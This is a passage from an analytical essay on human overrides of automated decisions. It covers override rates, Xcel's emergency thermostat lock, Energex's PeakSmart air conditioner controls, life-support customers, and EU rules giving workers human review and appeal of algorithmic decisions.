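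The limit also restricts how much a good adjustment can achieve. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that pricing software listed at $23 million. A manager who could change prices by at most 5% could have lowered it only to $21.85 million. Small adjustments suit software that often makes slight errors, but people also need a way to stop it when its output is absurd.

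These designs can be combined. A shop might let merchants change any order by up to 10% without explanation, require a reason for larger changes, and give wider limits to merchants whose past changes did well. The Zalando experiments suggest also having software block overrides predicted to fail. That could preserve the good ones, but the filter is trained on past overrides, so it may block a manager who is responding to something new. Where mistakes do little harm, a random sample of blocked overrides should take effect to test whether the filter is still accurate.

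### Reading an override rate

Organisations often track how frequently staff overrule the software, because it is easy to count. The number is hard to interpret by itself.

A rising override rate may mean that the software has fallen behind a changing world, or that staff have new incentives or have learned that nobody checks. After the new lung score was introduced in 2023, out-of-sequence allocation of lungs increased. HRSA (2026) reports that the network responded in June 2026 by proposing changes to the score to make lungs easier to place and improve compliance. These changes imply that the overrides were evidence that the formula gave too little weight to efficient placement. Patient groups disagreed with the direction of the policy. In a February 2026 letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and others wrote that the problem had "largely resolved itself" and that officials appeared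 to have overridden the unanimous advice of the network's lung committee. Recent monthly rates would show whether the rise had already reversed, but not whether the formula or the staff had been at fault.

A falling override rate is good if the software has improved, as at Alibaba, or if staff have stopped making harmful overrides. But the rate may also fall because staff record the same decisions differently. Yu and colleagues note that when a procurement organisation offers a kidney to many hospitals at once, the hospitals may have to enter ordinary refusals for the patients they pass over, so the bypass disappears from the data. Staff may also let a kidney go to waste because they fear an inquiry if they override the system. A regulator who sees the rate fall should therefore check discards, transplants and the use of vague codes over the same months.

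An override rate near zero can mean that the software is excellent, that overriding takes too many clicks, or that people approve whatever appears on the screen. Suppose the software is wrong in 3% of cases and staff overrule it in 0.1%. Even if every override is correct, staff catch only one error in thirty. A manager can check how often staff catch errors by occasionally inserting recommendations she knows to be wrong, with a safeguard so that they never take effect, and counting how many of them staff reject.

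## Securing consent, exit and appeal

Caretakers, merchants and dispatchers can sometimes overrule the software because such decisions are part of their job, but the people it manages rarely can. Those people need terms they understood beforehand and, if there is time, a warning. During an override, they need a way to exit if something is urgently wrong. Afterwards, they need compensation for losses they never agreed to bear and someone who can reverse the decision.

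### A locked thermostat in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, a hot day in Colorado, a power-plant unit went offline unexpectedly, and the electricity company Xcel Energy took control of the smart thermostats in about 22,000 homes. The households had joined its AC Rewards scheme, which lets the company adjust their cooling on hot days. They had been able to cancel adjustments in the past, but this time they couldn't change the temperature for hours.

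Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico found the thermostat stuck at 78 or 79 degrees (about 26 °C) when he tried to cool his partner's house near Denver. Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88. A thermostat set to 79 should turn on the cooling long before that, so those homes may have had weak air conditioners. Xcel may also have controlled some of the air conditioners differently, since its Minnesota terms allow it to switch a compressor off for 15 minutes at a time.

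Xcel's defence was that customers had agreed to this. Joining was voluntary, and members got a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year afterwards. According to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*, the company's website disclosed that a system emergency could, on rare occasions, trigger an event that customers can't override. Xcel had never used this power before in the scheme's six years, and it said it was not selling electricity to other states that day. Talarico said he had no idea the company could lock him out.

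The lock probably achieved less than the number of homes suggests, because it only made a difference in homes that would otherwise have opted out. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation of the scheme's 2020 season by the consultancy Guidehouse. About a fifth of the roughly 200 customers surveyed after events said they had opted out. If a fifth of the Colorado homes would have opted out in 2022, the lock kept about 4,400 of them in the event and made no difference to the other 17,800. Those 4,400 homes were also the ones where people most wanted to leave. Around 90% of customers in the evaluation expected to stay in the scheme, but they could still cancel an event when they were asked.

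### What consent to a rare clause covers

Xcel disclosed the clause and Talarico didn't know about it, so both sides may be right about the facts. People often accept terms they haven't read, and a contract would be useless if anyone could escape it by not reading it. But customers also form their idea of a scheme from how the company advertises it and how it has worked so far. In Colorado, members had learned from six summers of events that they could cancel. People are least likely to learn about a rarely used clause from experience, so it needs more prominence than the ordinary terms.

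A year before the lock, Guidehouse had found that customers misunderstood even the ordinary terms. Of 54 recent enrollees, only 10% expected events at the hours stated on the website. More than half expected a change of 2 or 3 degrees, but the actual change in 2020 was 4. The website listed email as a form of notice, but Xcel sent no such emails that year. After any given event, only 44% of the people surveyed knew it had happened.

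Guidehouse recommended explaining more clearly why events occur, how often and for how long. It also recommended that the marketing promote customers' control of their devices, since people who hadn't joined were reluctant to give it up. Both suggestions are reasonable, but promoting control makes an emergency lock more surprising unless the advertisement mentions it. In April 2022, four months before the lock, Xcel said it would improve its communications about enrolment and events that year. In August 2026 an enrolment page for the scheme still included the promise that customers could "opt out of any event, any time". It didn't mention the emergency exception, which may still apply.

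Customers and the company also meant different things by "emergency". For Talarico, it meant a danger to life or limb, such as a massive wildfire. Xcel Energy's Minnesota terms from 2019 tie a compulsory event to a "Level 2 Alert" under the rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. A regional coordinator issues the alert when a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. This is a good trigger because it depends on a physical shortage and somebody other than the utility declares it. But few people buying a thermostat would know what the term means. They would more easily understand "About once in six years, on a very hot day, you won't be able to turn up your cooling for up to four hours." Xcel could not have written that sentence from the Minnesota terms, which set no maximum for the length of a compulsory event or the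 indoor temperature.

A company can find out whether people really accept such a clause by offering it separately. Suppose one version of the scheme pays $25 a year and always lets the household cancel, while another pays $35 and includes the lock. If the company uses the lock for one afternoon in six years, the household earns an extra $60 for accepting it. A family with a newborn could take the first version. Some households would probably refuse the lock at any price, so the company would have fewer homes to control in an emergency, but it would know how many it could count on.

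Xcel also argued that taking part helps everybody by making the system more reliable. If a lock is necessary to prevent a blackout, Mill's argument about harm to others could justify it even for people who never agreed. But that argument applies to everyone who uses the grid, and only 22,190 of Xcel's 1.5 million customers in Colorado belonged to the scheme. Xcel locked their thermostats because it had the equipment in place and they had accepted payment. To justify burdening them and not their neighbours, Xcel has to rely on their consent, and therefore on what they understood when they signed up.

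### Air conditioners that came with the house

Energex, the electricity network company in south-east Queensland, runs a scheme called PeakSmart. It sends a signal to a small receiver inside a household's air conditioner to limit the machine to 75% or 50% of its power, or to switch off the compressor, the part that does the cooling. Householders received a cashback for having the receiver fitted, but some people live with one they never agreed to.

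Energex's *PeakSmart Program terms & conditions* (2025) allowed a building contractor to enrol a home with the owner's consent. The buyer then learned of the enrolment from a flyer, *You have a PeakSmart air conditioner installed in your new home*. The flyer says new residents won't notice a difference to their comfort, and that some models have no display to indicate an event. A resident of a warm house may therefore be unable to tell whether the network company or a fault is responsible.

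Anyone who moves out must tell the next owner or occupant about the receiver, but the terms don't say how Energex would know if they forgot. The cashback goes to the applicant, who may be a builder or a previous occupant, while the current occupant has the warm evenings. A builder may pass the cashback on through a lower price. Consent doesn't transfer to a new occupant along with the air conditioner. A new occupant who learns of the receiver and keeps it has arguably accepted it, but only if it is easy to have removed.

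To leave, the resident has to give seven days' written notice, then find and pay a qualified installer to remove the receiver, and remains in the scheme until Energex has it back. The terms provide no way to cancel a single event. Under them, leaving is also the resident's "sole remedy", as far as the law permits, if the scheme harms the air conditioner. Energex's *PeakSmart air conditioning* says that the scheme has closed to new participants but that existing devices will stay active. Over time, fewer of the people living with these devices will therefore have chosen them.

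PeakSmart benefits the grid. WattClarity's *A case study into reserve uncertainty during peak demand events* reports that it cut demand by up to 280 megawatts during a heatwave. Energex counts over 150,000 devices, so the reduction was up to roughly 2 kilowatts per device.

Energex's records partly support a widely repeated complaint that it limited almost 170,000 air conditioners six times in two months. Its public log, *PeakSmart events*, lists six occasions between 16 December 2023 and 27 January 2024 when the company capped air conditioners at half power without restricting the cap to a named area. Each cap lasted two or two and a half hours. The number of homes and businesses affected is less certain. The figure of "almost 170,000" appears on a page by One Nation, a political party that opposes the scheme, and Energex's own figure counts devices, of which some homes have more than one.

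The log also shows that the flyer's description is incomplete. On 8 December 2024 Energex switched compressors off in several areas near Brisbane, for six hours in one of them. The Brisbane radio station 4BC reported in *“Nothing new”: Energex cuts cooling in South East Queensland households* that more than 8,300 households in Logan and Ipswich were affected, apparently on that evening. Energex's spokesman said people would probably rather lose their cooling for a few hours than have an outage. Many would, but six hours without cooling is very different from the "economy mode" in the flyer, so residents who relied on the flyer had not agreed to it.

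### Homes with life-support equipment

A warm room is dangerous for some people. Under Energex's terms, PeakSmart is "not recommended" if somebody in the home needs temperature-sensitive life-support equipment. That warning can protect an applicant who is at risk, but not a patient who moves into a house where the receiver is already in the air conditioner.

In March 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator learned that a Queensland retailer had refused to register a customer as needing life support because the customer was moving into a home with a PeakSmart air conditioning unit, a device meant to protect the grid. Registration gives customers extra protections, such as against disconnection. In *Registration of life support customers at premises with PeakSmart air conditioning units* (2026), the regulator told companies that the device does not change their duty to register people who qualify.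 The retailer may have mistaken a warning about air conditioning for a rule about who could register.

Energex's *PeakSmart air conditioner device removal for Life Support customers* offers these customers free removal of the receiver if they live in an area where the company might call an event. Energex acknowledges that a previous occupant may have joined the scheme. It says removal takes no more than ten minutes and doesn't require entering the home. Energex could therefore offer every new occupant the same service at a modest cost, instead of asking them to hire an electrician.

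The offer also depends on Energex knowing who needs it. The letter may never reach a household that a retailer has wrongly refused to register, or someone with a heart condition who owns no medical equipment. Some utilities check when people apply. SMUD, the municipal utility in Sacramento, California, warns applicants in its *Peak Conserve FAQs* that being on its discounted rate for medical equipment can affect whether they may join. This screening is cheap, but it misses people who fall ill after joining, so a scheme still needs to let people opt out on the day.

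### A way out while the event lasts

An urgent exit has to work within minutes. *How can I opt out of an Active Savings Event?*, a help page from the thermostat maker Sensi, tells users they can't leave a mandatory event and should contact their energy provider. That only helps if somebody at the provider answers the phone during a regional emergency and can release a single thermostat. An operator who removes the opt-out button should test this phone route before relying on it.

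A simpler safeguard is a maximum indoor temperature. Suppose the limit is 82 degrees. When a room reaches it, the thermostat, which already measures the temperature, lets the air conditioner run again, and nobody has to call or prove that they are ill. Guidehouse suggested in 2021 that Xcel consider a temperature threshold if it didn't have one. However, an old air conditioner may be unable to cool a room that has already reached 82, and 82 is too warm for some patients.

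The operator could also let a household leave at once by stating that somebody is unwell, and check a sample of these claims later. As with ordinary opt-outs, recruiting some extra homes would make up for a few exits, but if half the households left, the scheme would be of little use in an emergency. The operator needs to know in advance which is more likely, and a short drill each spring would help. Energex has tested its signal for as little as two minutes. A drill of that length would reveal faulty equipment and teach customers that a lock exists before they face one on the hottest day of the year.

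Sudden faults leave little time for notice, but a utility can still tell customers when the event should end and how to get urgent help, and pay them afterwards. With 15 events, as in 2020, a $25 annual credit comes to $1.67 an event, and Xcel's Minnesota terms add nothing for an event that customers can't cancel. If the company had to pay each household a further $20 for every compulsory event, it would have a reason to use them sparingly, and the people who sat in the heat would be compensated.

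### When refusing can cost a livelihood

A worker who refuses a shift may lose the job, so signing a contract that mentions scheduling software is weak evidence that the worker accepts what the software does. Notice and appeal matter more at work because workers lose so much by quitting.

This kind of management is already common. For *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States whether their firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition covers fairly ordinary programs, so these figures don't show how many firms let software make decisions alone.

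Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but about 28% worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% that they couldn't easily follow the software's logic. A similar share thought the tools didn't adequately protect workers' health. Workers would normally ask a manager for an explanation, but a manager who can't follow the software may respond to an appeal only by repeating its output.

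Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola took that problem to court in the Netherlands. With some exceptions, European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions. The court also required Ola to explain its use of automated fraud scores and earnings profiles, and ruled that the companies couldn't use trade secrecy to withhold every explanation.

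Under the rulings, a company has to demonstrate human review. An employee who reviewed 200 suspended accounts in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each, hardly enough to read a driver's explanation and check it against the trip records. More time wouldn't help much if the employee saw only the data that led the software to suspend the driver. A real review requires independent information and the authority to overturn the suspension.

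### What the law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive sets out these requirements in more detail for companies that organise work through an app or website. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and can then ask for a review. The company has two weeks to give a precise and reasoned reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

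The directive also protects the reviewers. They must have the training and authority to override the software, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Without that protection, an employee could lose their job for reversing too many suspensions. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

Two weeks is quick for an institution, but a suspended driver who usually earns €600 a week goes without €1,200 in that time. Even if the appeal succeeds and the money comes later, a driver who lives from week to week may have missed the rent. A company could keep the account open during the review unless there is a danger to passengers, or pay part of the driver's usual earnings until it decides.

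The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of employers. It treats many systems that recruit, evaluate, promote or dismiss workers as high-risk, along with some that allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. Employers who use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The systems must allow those people to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment. Until then, workers outside platform companies must rely mostly on data protection law and ordinary employment law.

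California adopted a law in September 2026 on firing decisions that AI makes alone. Any such rule depends on what counts as a human decision. If a manager's click is enough, an employer can comply without changing anything, an arrangement the Amsterdam court rejected.

### What to audit

An operator may write good terms and then apply them badly. Five sets of figures, published at least once a year, would let outsiders notice this.

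| What to publish | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| How often overrides happen and how long they last | Events become longer or harsher while the description stays the same |
| Who bears them | The same district, shift or group keeps appearing |
| Refusals | The rate falls because the operator has removed people who refuse |
| Appeals upheld | Almost none succeed, or a large share do |
| Changes to the emergency threshold | The definition widens without new evidence about the system |

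Energex's log shows how much a plain list of events can reveal. Excluding tests, most entries until 2017 are caps at 75% of power, and all entries from 2018 to 2021 are caps at 50%. Between 2022 and February 2026, there are 18 entries for 50% caps and 11 for switching the compressor off. One day can have several entries because Energex controls areas separately. Extreme weather may justify the harsher measures, as Energex says, but anyone who joined in 2015 is now in a noticeably stricter scheme.

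The log also records where the local events took place. The area around the North Maclean substation lost its cooling for more than five hours in December 2024 and for six hours in January 2026, then had a 50% cap three weeks later. A weak piece of the network could explain the pattern. If so, residents could reasonably ask when Energex will strengthen it, and whether they should get more than people whose air conditioners Energex rarely restricts. AEMO's reports on the solar cuts in South Australia are a good standard for such a log because they give a reason and a quantity for each episode.

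Refusal rates can mislead when a company can remove the customers who refuse. In *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), Xcel Energy told South Dakota's utility regulator that it tracks opt-outs and may remove customers who abuse them. Suppose 100 households in a scheme of 1,000 refuse every event, and the other 900 refuse 2% of the time. If the company removes the 100, the overall refusal rate falls from 11.8% to 2%, and the scheme looks far more popular although nobody has changed their mind. The company should therefore publish the number of removals next to the refusal rate.

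Appeals need auditing because they reveal mistakes only in the decisions people contest. If drivers appeal against 40 of 1,000 suspensions and win 20, half of the contested decisions were wrong. The other 960 drivers may have accepted a fair decision, given up, or not known that they could appeal. If only 5% of their suspensions were wrong, that would add 48 mistakes, more than twice as many as the appeals uncovered. An auditor can estimate the actual number by reviewing a random sample of the uncontested suspensions. If almost no appeals succeed, the same review would show whether the original decisions were careful or the reviewers uphold every suspension.

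Changes to the emergency threshold may be the hardest to notice, because an operator can make them without sending a command. Xcel's Minnesota terms tied compulsory events to a grid alert, but the terms could change at any time. In *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019), Xcel Energy told South Dakota's regulator that it could call such events if the regional grid operator required them. The two triggers may be equivalent in practice, but a customer couldn't tell from the wording. An operator should publish the old and new wording side by side, with the reason for the change and the number of past events that the new wording would have made compulsory. If that number rises from one in six years to ten in the same period, the operator should ask its customers to consent again.
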